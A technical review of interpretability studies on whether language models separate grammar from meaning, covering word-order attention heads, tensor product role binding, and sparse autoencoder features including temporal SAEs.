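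Even in those models, the effect of word order alone was at most 0.10. For modal verbs, it appeared in only one direction. The probability rose by 0.10 in Llama 3 and 0.12 in Aya when the patch should have moved the infinitive to the front, but it did not rise in either model when the patch should have moved the modal verb to the front. In a set of 27 natural sentences, word order and language changed at the same layer in Llama 3, though this is too few sentences to be conclusive.

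In this study, "syntax" means only word order. A change from *voiture* to *verte* also changes the concept, from a car to a colour. Layer 14 might therefore hold a general rule such as "adjective before noun", or it might just indicate which English word to translate next. Either would count as choosing a word order, but only the rule would be much like the grammar that linguists describe.

In these prompts, word order also depends entirely on the language. The noun always comes first in French and the adjective always comes first in Dutch, so the model never has to produce Dutch words in French order. A patch that changes word order could be transferring an early, incomplete signal for "Dutch" that is strong enough to affect the order but too weak to change the vocabulary.

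### Attention heads that respond to word order

The researchers looked for attention heads that affect word order whatever the language. They patched each head separately in the layer where word order changed, then divided the probability of a given word after the patch by the average for all heads in that layer. A ratio of 1 means the head has average influence. In Llama 3 and Aya, a single head stood out, with ratios of up to about 3 to 5 for words that fit the patched-in order. The strongest head in mGPT reached only about 1.4 and also affected the language.

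They then replaced the head's output during translation into French with its average output during translation into another language. If the head encodes word order, the Vietnamese average should change little, because Vietnamese also puts the noun first. The German average should shift the prediction towards the adjective, which comes first in German, without making German words more likely.

This is broadly what happened. Averages from languages with a different word order changed the choice between noun and adjective more than averages from languages with the same order, and neither had much effect on the choice of language. The effect on word order was small, as expected from changing a single head, and weaker in Aya. It disappeared in both Aya and Llama 3 when the model was translating into German. Still, French and Vietnamese are unrelated, so this provides better evidence for a separate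 word-order signal than the layer experiment did. Results for verbs and objects were comparable, which suggests that the heads' role is not limited to noun phrases.

However, the heads' average outputs were no more similar for languages that share a word order than for languages that don't. *Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that the heads perform the same function across languages without representing word order in a shared form. But the comparison used each head's whole output, so a shared direction for word order could exist and contribute too little to affect the overall similarity.

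## How models join words to grammatical roles

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same words and the same part-of-speech template, but they describe different events. A model that stored only a sentence's words and template would give both sentences the same vector. To tell them apart, it also has to store which noun is the subject, which is a fact about both grammar and meaning.

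### Subjects and agents

Subject and object are grammatical roles. Agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on) are thematic roles, which are part of a sentence's meaning. The subject is the agent in a simple active sentence but not in a passive one.

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog | man | dog | man |
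| The man bit the dog | man | man | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man | dog | man | dog |

A representation of meaning should place "The dog bit the man" close to "The man was bitten by the dog", while a representation of grammar should place it close to "The man bit the dog". A reader has to combine the positions of the nouns with the form of the verb to identify the agent.

### Multiplying words by roles

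Cognitive scientists call the task of recording which word fills which role the binding problem. Adding vectors does not solve it. If *dog* is (2, 1) and *man* is (0, 3), the nouns add up to (2, 4) in both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", leaving out the verb, which is the same in each. Adding a vector for each role, say (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, gives (3, 5) for both sentences, because nothing ties a role to a word.

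In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector by the vector of its role and then adds up the products:

*T* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector of a word (the "filler"), *r*ᵢ is the vector of its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The result is a grid with a row for each entry of the word vector and a column for each entry of the role vector. *Dog* as subject has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and *man* as object has (0, 0) and (0, 3). Adding these grids produces the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) for "The dog bit the man". The same method produces (0, 2) and (3, 1) for "The man bit the dog".

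Multiplying the grid by the subject vector (1, 0) gives its first column. For "The dog bit the man", that column is (2, 1), the vector for *dog*. This step, called unbinding, recovers each word without error as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

The roles don't each need their own column. If subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1), the first column is *dog* + *man* = (2, 4) in both sentences. The second is *dog* − *man* = (2, −2) when the dog bites and (−2, 2) when the man does. Deleting the second column would remove both the grammatical contrast between subject and object and the difference in meaning between the sentences. But the column doesn't encode only grammar, since its values also depend on the two nouns.

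If nouns occur equally often in both roles, the second column averages to zero over many sentences. Subtracting a template's average would then preserve the information about who bit whom. This makes it less likely that the loss of information about noun positions explains the asymmetry Acevedo and colleagues found.

### Fitting the formula to language models

In 2018, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* fitted this formula to recurrent networks. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied it to three language models and three embedding models (models trained to produce one vector per text). Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For the language models, they used the last layer's hidden state at the full stop.

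They approximated each vector as *W* *T* + *b*, where *T* is the grid written out as one list, *W* is a linear map and *b* is a constant. They trained the word vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to minimise the squared error. On new sentences, the formula explained 90 to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64 to 74% in the language models'.

This fit alone does not show that the models bind words to roles. The word vectors had at least 128 entries for 82 words, and the role vectors had four entries for three roles, so *W* can map every pair of word and role to its own vector. The formula could therefore fit equally well if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had nothing in common.

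A better test leaves some pairs out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy kept seven nouns out of subject position and seven others out of object position, then tested the formula on sentences containing the omitted pairs. In the embedding models, the formula explained 95% of the variation on average, compared with 97% for familiar pairs. This is encouraging, although most of the test sentences had only one unfamiliar pair.

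McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a stricter version on seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate network to write out a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, then gave that network the formula's approximation of the hidden state. If three word-role pairs are new and the formula doesn't capture which word goes in which role, there are six ways to place the words, so the network should succeed one time in six. It did substantially better than such guessing for all seven models. The models therefore seem to represent a word similarly in different roles.

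### Deriving a sparse autoencoder

Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without training them in the usual way. In the toy example, unbinding the subject and taking the dot product of the result with the vector for *dog* gives 5 when the dog is the subject and 3 when the man is. Undoing *W*, unbinding and taking the dot product are all linear steps, so together they amount to projecting the hidden state onto one direction. An SAE feature does the same and then sets negative values to zero.

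They made one such feature for each of 159 concepts: 77 nouns as subject, 77 nouns as object, and five verbs. Every concept pairs a word with a syntactic position, such as "subject-actor", so no feature represents *actor* or subjects in general. They measured a feature's quality as the probability that it is more active on a random sentence containing its concept than on one without it. The table compares these features with those of ordinary SAEs, which the researchers matched to the best-fitting concept after training.

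| Model | Variation explained by the formula | Feature quality, ordinary SAE | Feature quality, derived SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 72.52% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 92.63% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 80.84% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 94.11% | 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 93.97% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 97.94% | 99.92% |

The quality scores are a very weak test of role binding. A "subject-actor" feature that responded to *actor* anywhere in a sentence would wrongly respond only to sentences with *actor* as the object, which make up one in 77 of the sentences without the concept. Even if it responded as strongly to all of these as to sentences with *actor* as the subject, it would score 99.4%.

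The derived SAEs also reconstructed 92 to 99% of the variation in the vectors. In the language models, this is much more than the formula explained, probably because a feature can take any positive value, whereas the formula treats a word as either present or absent. The reconstruction score is therefore not good evidence for the formula.

Linear probes derived from the same formula provide better evidence. They had to identify the subject and the object separately, so a probe that did not distinguish the roles would be right only about half the time. Accuracy was at least 99.8% for EmbeddingGemma and about 90% for ModernBERT.

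Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the formula could predict the effects of activation patching. Their prompts had the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be *actor*. Changing *actor* to *linguist* with the formula had almost exactly the same effect as copying in hidden states from a prompt about a linguist. But a model could complete these prompts by choosing the noun that appeared only once, without working out who sees whom.

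### Word position or grammatical role

In sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the subject is always the second word and the object is always the last. The formula would fit just as well if its roles were "second word" and "last word", so these experiments cannot show that the models represent subjects.

McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence structure, using passives, relative clauses and subordinate clauses, so that words in the same position could have different grammatical roles. They then fitted the formula twice, once defining a word's role as its distance from the start and end of the sentence, and once as its place in the syntax tree. At the full stop, position fitted substantially better in all seven models, even when the separate network had to write out the syntax tree instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order.

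The result was different for OpenAI's GPT-OSS when it had to rewrite sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the sentence's tokens at every layer, and replacements based on grammatical roles worked best. They could also change a word's role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* as the object's adjective and added it back as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Across 31 types of edit, including some in arithmetic, logic and code, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average.

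The researchers checked whether these edits did more than move words along the sentence by comparing edits that fitted a sentence's structure with edits that fitted only its word order. The structural edits nearly always worked. The word-order edits mostly failed, although they worked up to about half the time in some sentences with relative clauses.

Editing only a word's own hidden states changed its identity almost as well as editing those of all later words too. The same method worked much less well for changing the word's grammatical role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and its role across several tokens. An experiment that removes grammar from a single token could miss much of this structure.

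### Tests of who did what to whom

The sentences that GPT-OSS turned into passives had active main clauses, so their subjects were also their agents. Denning and colleagues separated subject from agent by comparing each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the original's hidden state was more similar to the reversed sentence's than to the passive's. But the 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive more similar to the original.

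Some of the difference may come from vocabulary, since the reversed sentence has the same words as the original and the passive adds *was* and *by*. "The attorney rescued the writer" means almost the same as the original, but in all four models it was also less similar to the original than the reversed sentence was.

Hidden states could still contain thematic roles in a part too small to affect the overall similarity between whole states. To look for such a part, Denning and colleagues wrote sentences about giving in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier on pairs of sentences from ten constructions to detect whether both sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

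Accuracy with hidden states was mostly below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, had accuracies from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers left out, so it had not learned a general rule. The weights of single attention heads in BERT worked better. The best head reached 79%, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver, whichever was the subject.

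This comparison favours the attention heads. Their weights come already sorted by word, for example as the weight from *gave* to *man*, so the same number means the same thing in every sentence. If hidden states follow the tensor product formula, exchanging giver and receiver changes them by

(*man* − *woman*) ⊗ (*giver* − *receiver*)

or its negative. For a lawyer and an author, the change points in another direction. A linear classifier needs one direction that works for all the noun pairs, so it can easily miss roles that are there.

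The hidden states of similar models contain enough information to work out who acted. McCoy and colleagues used a separate network to perfectly reconstruct simple sentences like "The captain helped the baker" from the hidden state at the full stop alone, so that state must encode which noun came first. But word order identifies the agent only in combination with the verb's form. The model may store the order at the full stop and work out the agent elsewhere, such as in attention heads.

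The evidence from attention heads is also limited. Denning and colleagues tested them only in BERT, because their method needs heads that can attend to later words in the sentence, and the heads in most current models cannot. They did not disable the best head, so we don't know whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which BERT-type models learned an invented verb from active sentences but did not extend it to passives. A Korean version of GPT-2 identified thematic roles well only in some conditions and seemed to rely partly on the assumption that the agent comes first.

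Models can also use the verb's meaning to predict the agent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the openings of passive sentences whose verbs make either a person or an inanimate cause more likely after *by*, and traced this preference to a small set of components. A model that completes such a sentence correctly may have relied on what usually does the action instead of on grammar.

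### What this means for separating grammar from meaning

If meaning covers only a sentence's topic and vocabulary, a model could store it separately from grammar. If meaning also includes who did what to whom, the two can't be fully separated, because identifying the agent requires some information about structure as well as word meanings. A model could still work out the agent from the grammar and then store it in the same form for active and passive sentences. Meaning would then depend on grammar during processing but not in the final representation. The best evidence so far for such a form comes from BERT's attention heads.

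Role binding also complicates the search for separate directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the contents of each square from this network. They could calculate these probes from a shared set of vectors for squares and colours, and they suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure. Likewise, "dog as subject" and "dog as object" could look like two separate directions in a language model even if both are built from the same vector for *dog*.

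Experiments that remove grammar could directly test whether thematic roles (who did what to whom) remain. The paraphrase search by Acevedo and colleagues rarely depended on these roles. A harder test would check whether "The dog bit the man" is still closer to "The man was bitten by the dog" than to "The man bit the dog" after the removal. The intact hidden states in Denning and colleagues' four models already fail this kind of comparison, so the test would need a measure that can detect roles before anything is removed.

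## What sparse autoencoder features respond to

Zhang and McCoy could derive features such as "subject-actor" because they had chosen every word and role in their sentences. Nobody has a list of the features in ordinary text, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's hidden states and then examine which inputs activate each feature it has learned. If some features responded only to grammar and others only to meaning, the SAE would have separated the two without labels.

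### From a hidden state to a list of features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a list of feature activations *f*, and the decoder turns this list back into an approximation of *h*:

*f* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most activations to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² over millions of hidden states, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

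An SAE has many more features than the hidden state has entries. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) turned the 2,304 entries of each hidden state in Gemma 2 2B into about 16,000 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that without a limit on active features, an SAE could copy each neuron into its own feature, which would reconstruct the hidden state perfectly but reveal nothing. Two common ways to limit active features are keeping only the *k* largest activations and adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the total activation.

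The limit affects which features an SAE learns. Suppose a noun's hidden state has two entries, one for how plural it is and one for how strongly it refers to people. *Lamps* is (3, 0), *woman* is (0, 4) and *women* is (3, 4). Suppose the SAE can use only one feature per noun. If it has a plural feature with the direction (1, 0) and a person feature with the direction (0, 1), its closest reconstruction of *women* is 4 × (0, 1) = (0, 4), which has a squared error of 9.

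A third feature could be added with the direction (0.6, 0.8). For *women*, the encoder computes 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along this direction, more than the 3 for plural and the 4 for person. The decoder outputs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no error.

The new feature responds to plural words for people, so it mixes grammar and meaning, although the hidden state represented them in perpendicular directions. The plural feature no longer activates on *women*, a problem known as feature absorption. If the SAE could use two features per noun, it would not need the mixed one. Real SAEs can use more than two, but they also have far more to represent, so the same limit could explain the feature for plural words for people that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M.

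### Why many features are local

Many SAE features respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Bhalla and colleagues found more than fifty features in one layer of a public SAE that activate on the word *the*. They attribute this to SAE training, which treats every token as an independent example. Shuffling the hidden states after the model computes them would not change the loss, so training does not favor features that stay active throughout a passage.

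The limit on active features probably adds to this bias. A feature for physics would be one of the 20 active features allowed on every token of a physics text, though it might reduce the error only slightly on most of them. A feature for *the* is active only on that word, where it may remove much of the error.

This is only a tendency. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE with that many features has room for some that respond to topics as well as some that respond to words such as *the*.

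A small experiment suggests that topic information may also be spread across features that don't stand out individually. The exploratory blog post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares the same content written in different forms, such as a mathematical statement in symbols, in words and in prose. The features that stood out for one form overlapped with those for another form of the same topic by only 15% in GPT-2 Small and 18% in Gemma 2 9B. But the complete lists of activations were more alike for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics. The post uses "syntax" to mean mainly notation, and picking features that stand out for one notation favours features tied to it.

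### Number, gender and tense across languages

Translating the input is one way to check whether a feature is tied to particular words. A feature that responds to plural nouns in English, Turkish and Hebrew can't be a detector for the English ending *-s*.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of up to 23 languages, and estimated how much every SAE feature contributed to each probe's output. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe.

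For the same concept, these lists overlapped by up to 50% between languages. The measure divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on at least one list, so two lists of 32 that overlap by 50% share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Llama 3's features overlapped about as much as Aya's, although over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Aya's developers had balanced its languages.

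In the ablation test, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average performance of Llama 3's probes fell to 61%, which was close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depended mostly on a small set of features common to many languages. The selection method partly explains this result, because the researchers also ranked the features by the strength of their effect, so the top quarter was bound to include many of the strongest.

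A probe may use features that the model does not use, so the researchers also tested the features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough, though not for every concept, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. Some edits produced nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

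These results fit the evidence that a direction for grammatical number in one language also works in others, but they are better evidence that grammar can be separated from vocabulary than that it can be separated from meaning. Number, gender and tense are grammatical categories that also carry meaning. A translation that changes *walks* to *walked* describes a different event, and one that changes *parent* to *parents* adds a person. Brinkmann and colleagues checked for side effects on other grammatical categories, but not on the rest of the sentence's content.

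The categories also overlapped with each other, with pairs sharing an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features. Singular and masculine shared 40.6%, probably because many languages express both in one word, as French does with *il* ("he").

### One property at a time

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly, looking for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that correspond to 145 linguistic properties in English or Chinese, from past tense and relative clauses to metaphor and politeness. For each property, they collected 50 sentences that have it and 50 edited versions that lack it. For instance, "Her eyes shine like stars" becomes "Her eyes shine".

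Jing and colleagues scored each feature on two probabilities. The first is the probability that a feature switches on when the property is added, given that it was off before. The second is the probability that it switches off when the property is removed, given that it was on. They combined the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low, and had GPT-4o check the ten best features for each property. The selected features for English scored on average 0.75 for word forms, 0.82 for syntax, 0.78 for semantics and 0.79 for pragmatics (how people use language in context). These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same sentences used to choose the features.

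The edits also change more than the linguistic property they target. Jing and colleagues intended them to preserve a sentence's meaning, but removing the simile "like stars" also removes a comparison and two words. A feature that responded only to the word *like* would score well. One politeness pair contrasts "Would you please sit down" with "Please sit down", and a feature that responds only to *would* passes that test too. High scores therefore don't show whether a feature responds to a linguistic property or to a word that usually accompanies it.

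Next, they changed the features while the model wrote, setting a feature to 10 to strengthen a property or to 0 to weaken it. GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent. The table shows how often the property changed in the intended direction, compared with making the same change to random features.

| Property | Strengthened | Random features | Weakened | Random features |
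|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Strengthening a feature worked better than removing it. For every property except politeness, removing the feature was at most 8 percentage points more effective than removing random features, a difference of only four trials out of 50. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features control each property, so the others compensate when one is removed. However, removing up to four simile or politeness features at once was hardly more effective than removing one.

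They also sorted the layers into four stages, from word forms and basic syntax in layers 0 to 2 up to figures of speech in layers 17 to 31. The order resembles the disputed pipeline for BERT, but it is based on only 50 English sentences, and the stages overlap. For instance, metaphor is prominent in both layers 3 to 8 and layers 17 to 31.

In their comparison of languages, English and Chinese shared more features for semantics and pragmatics than for word forms and syntax. This does not necessarily contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, who compared languages only on categories that those languages mark. The comparison of English and Chinese included only two properties of word forms, and Chinese words barely change form for number or tense. A model is less likely to use the same plural feature for both languages when Chinese usually leaves the plural unmarked.

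### Looking for an error detector

If a model separated grammar from meaning, it might have features that respond to grammatical errors whatever the sentence is about. Hardy and Padó (2026, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*) searched for such features in six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They used BLiMP's sentence pairs for 13 grammatical phenomena.

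For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, then set them to zero. A true error detector should pass three tests: removing it should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The selected features also had to differ from random ones in the expected way.

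The features often passed the first test but rarely all three in the same layer. In GPT-2, features for two phenomena passed all three, but only one of these results was statistically significant. Each Qwen model had features that passed for one phenomenon, without statistical significance, and the Gemma models had none. Removing GPT-2's candidate features for subject-verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but also that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Features like these seem to respond to something more general, such as how unusual a sentence is. Hardy and Padó also found no feature that served all 13 phenomena, just as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found no such neuron.

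However, the third test is stricter than its description. It compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the removal, rather than how much each changed, so features pass only if the altered model assigns higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences on average. For agreement between determiner and noun, removal raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.05. This roughly fourfold difference is in the right direction, but it counts as a failure because GPT-2 still assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentences. The study is therefore good evidence against clean error detectors among these features, but much weaker evidence against partly selective ones.

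### Relations between word meanings

Scattered features are also a problem in SAE studies of meaning. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between words: synonyms (*happy* and *joyful*), antonyms (*happy* and *sad*), more general words (*dog* and *animal*) and more specific ones (*dog* and *beagle*). They placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a probe to identify the relation, with unrelated pairs as a fifth option.

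In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 84% for more specific words, 75% for more general words and 74% for synonyms. The similarity of hidden states did not distinguish synonyms from antonyms in the middle layers, which makes sense because opposites occur in similar contexts. This is another case where comparing whole vectors misses information that a probe can detect.

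To find out how many SAE features carry a relation, Diera and Scherp ranked the features by their weight in a probe and used at most 327 of them, or 1% of the dictionary. They needed 256 features in Llama, and 296 in each of two smaller models, to reach 90% of the effect of all 327. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of features, so no small group of features produced most of it.

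In Llama, adding the selected features to unrelated word pairs increased the share that the probe assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points, depending on the relation. Removing the features from related pairs was less effective, changing the probe's output for 62% of antonyms but only 24% of synonyms. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

Diera and Scherp stress that these figures describe the probe, not what Llama writes. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum, so changing the features with the largest weights almost necessarily shifts it. The probe may also have learned something simpler than the relation. When the researchers reversed the order of the words and expected the opposite output, accuracy on the pairs with a more specific word fell from 89% to 65%. A probe that recognised general words like *animal*, without identifying which word's category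 includes the other, could produce such a drop.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues tried to change what SAEs learn by using token order. They assume that meaning generally changes slowly over a text and that syntax changes quickly. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", for example, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only at words like *plants*.

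Their temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for "high-level" information and leaves 80% for "low-level" information. It has one reconstruction loss for each of two stages:

*L*₁ = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(high-level features only)‖²

*L*₂ = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(all features)‖²

The high-level features have to reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can on their own, and the low-level features then fill in what is missing. This part of the design comes from the earlier Matryoshka SAE, which is a useful comparison because it has the same 20/80 split but no loss term for consistency over time.

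The new part is a contrastive loss like the one Saha and colleagues used for syntax twins, except that the matching pair consists of two adjacent tokens:

*L*₃ = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ⁻)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ⁻)) ]

Here *z*ᵢ is the list of high-level activations at a token, *z*ᵢ⁻ is the list at the previous token, and the *z*ⱼ⁻ also include tokens from other texts. "Sim" is cosine similarity. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction. The SAE minimises the sum of all the losses.

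The comparison with other texts prevents the trivial solution of making the high-level features the same everywhere. With two texts and constant features, every similarity is 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the features match within each text but have nothing in common between texts, the similarities are 1 and 0 respectively, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

### Topics, questions and word classes

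Bhalla and colleagues tested what the features encode by running exam questions through Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and training probes on the SAE activations. To measure semantics, the probes predicted the question's subject, such as high school European history. To measure context, they predicted which question a token came from, and to measure syntax, they predicted the token's word class.

In both models, the temporal SAE was clearly better than a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE for subject and question, and about as good for word class. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and other web text. The new loss made reconstruction only slightly worse. In Pythia, the temporal SAE explained 94% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 95% for the others, and in Gemma 75%, compared with 75 to 76%.

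Information about subject and question was mostly in the high-level features, but information about word class was spread equally over both groups of features. This is because the first reconstruction loss trains the high-level features to describe each hidden state as well as they can alone, and word class accounts for much of the difference between tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues also measured smoothness. For each active feature, they took the largest change in activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state, then averaged these values across features. Lower scores mean smoother features.

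| Model | SAE | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| | Ordinary | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| | Ordinary | 0.13 | – | – |

Taken together, the temporal SAE's features are hardly smoother than those of other SAEs. Training has mainly sorted them into a group that changes slowly and a group that changes quickly. The smoothness of the high-level features is expected because the loss rewards it directly. The low-level features are more interesting because no loss required them to change quickly.

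The balance between grammar and meaning depends on the autoencoder's design. The next table shows how the accuracy of probes trained on five features changed in Pythia-160M when Bhalla and colleagues altered one design choice at a time.

| Change to the temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
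| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise changes without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing tokens further apart, or reserving more features for slow information, made word class harder to read. Both changes made the individual question easier to recognise, but helped little or not at all with recognising its subject.

### Preference data and steering

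Bhalla and colleagues tested the temporal SAE on a dataset Anthropic released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Each entry contains two replies to the same prompt, one that a human rater chose and one the rater rejected. For the first 1,000 entries, they identified which features were more active on average in the rejected replies.

Several of these features were obviously related to harm, with labels such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others seemed irrelevant, including "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". The researchers traced these to reply length. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens, compared with 37.8 for chosen ones. Raters often had to choose between a long, harmful answer and a short, unhelpful one, and they tended to prefer the short one. A model trained on such choices could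 learn to be brief or evasive instead of harmless.

Counting tokens would have revealed the difference in length more easily, but only if someone had thought to count them. The Matryoshka SAE mostly produced unrelated features, such as one for bicycle parts. The temporal SAE's list was not entirely about meaning either. The feature with the largest difference was labeled "varied text concepts", and another in the top 15 responded to the word *the*.

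To test steering, they strengthened 30 features one at a time in Gemma 2 2B and had Llama 3.3 70B grade whether the text contained the concept and whether it was coherent. At the same rate of success in getting the concept into the text, steering with the temporal SAE produced more coherent text than steering with the Matryoshka SAE they had trained or the best public SAE for the same model. When they very strongly amplified a temporal SAE feature for medical case reports, Gemma still wrote about a 42-year-old patient's chest X-ray, whereas with the matching Matryoshka feature it repeated digits.

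Part of this advantage may come from smoothness alone. Steering activates a feature on every token, which is normal for a feature that stays active throughout a passage but highly unusual for one that responds to a single word. The comparison with the public SAE is also uneven, because the researchers matched features by their descriptions and the public features were often narrower. The counterpart of "vaccines", for example, was a feature for viruses, their genetic material and laboratory procedures. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a text close to the topic may still not fit such a narrow description.

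### Slow grammar and fast meaning

The assumption behind the method holds for many features, but many others are exceptions. The meaning of a single word can matter at one token but not at the next. In an example from Jing and colleagues, a pronoun activated a feature for *apple*, the thing it referred to, at layer 15 but not at layer 6. What a pronoun refers to is part of a sentence's meaning, yet the next word may refer to something else.

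Grammar can also change slowly. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet in the hall are", the model has to retain the fact that *keys* is plural for eight words. A relative clause can last for a whole line, and a story may stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages. A text's language, its author's style and its layout also change slowly, but they are neither grammar nor meaning in the usual sense.

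The probing tests could not detect these exceptions because they used one slow property to represent meaning and one fast property to represent syntax. An exam question's subject area stays the same from its first token to its last, while word class changes at almost every token. A method that sorts features by how quickly they change will therefore appear to sort them by meaning and grammar. A fairer test would add a fast property of meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a living thing, and a slow property of grammar, such as whether a token is inside a relative clause. If the high-level features predicted the relative-clause property better than the living-thing property, the method would be separating features by speed rather than by meaning and grammar.

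The steering test hints that the low-level group also contains features about meaning. In the paper's notation, the high-level features come first, which means roughly the first 3,200 of about 16,000. But seven of the steered features fall outside that range, including numbers 10,213 for vaccines, 8,147 for smells and 6,988 for hope. All seven are about meaning, yet they belong to the low-level group if the trained SAE follows the same numbering.

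The method partly finds a division in the model and partly imposes one. It finds the information that changes slowly. The encoder sees only one hidden state at a time, not the neighbouring tokens, so it can make a feature consistent over time only if each hidden state already contains information that persists. In a text spliced together from unrelated passages, some features even stayed active after the topic had changed, which suggests that the model carries old context forward.

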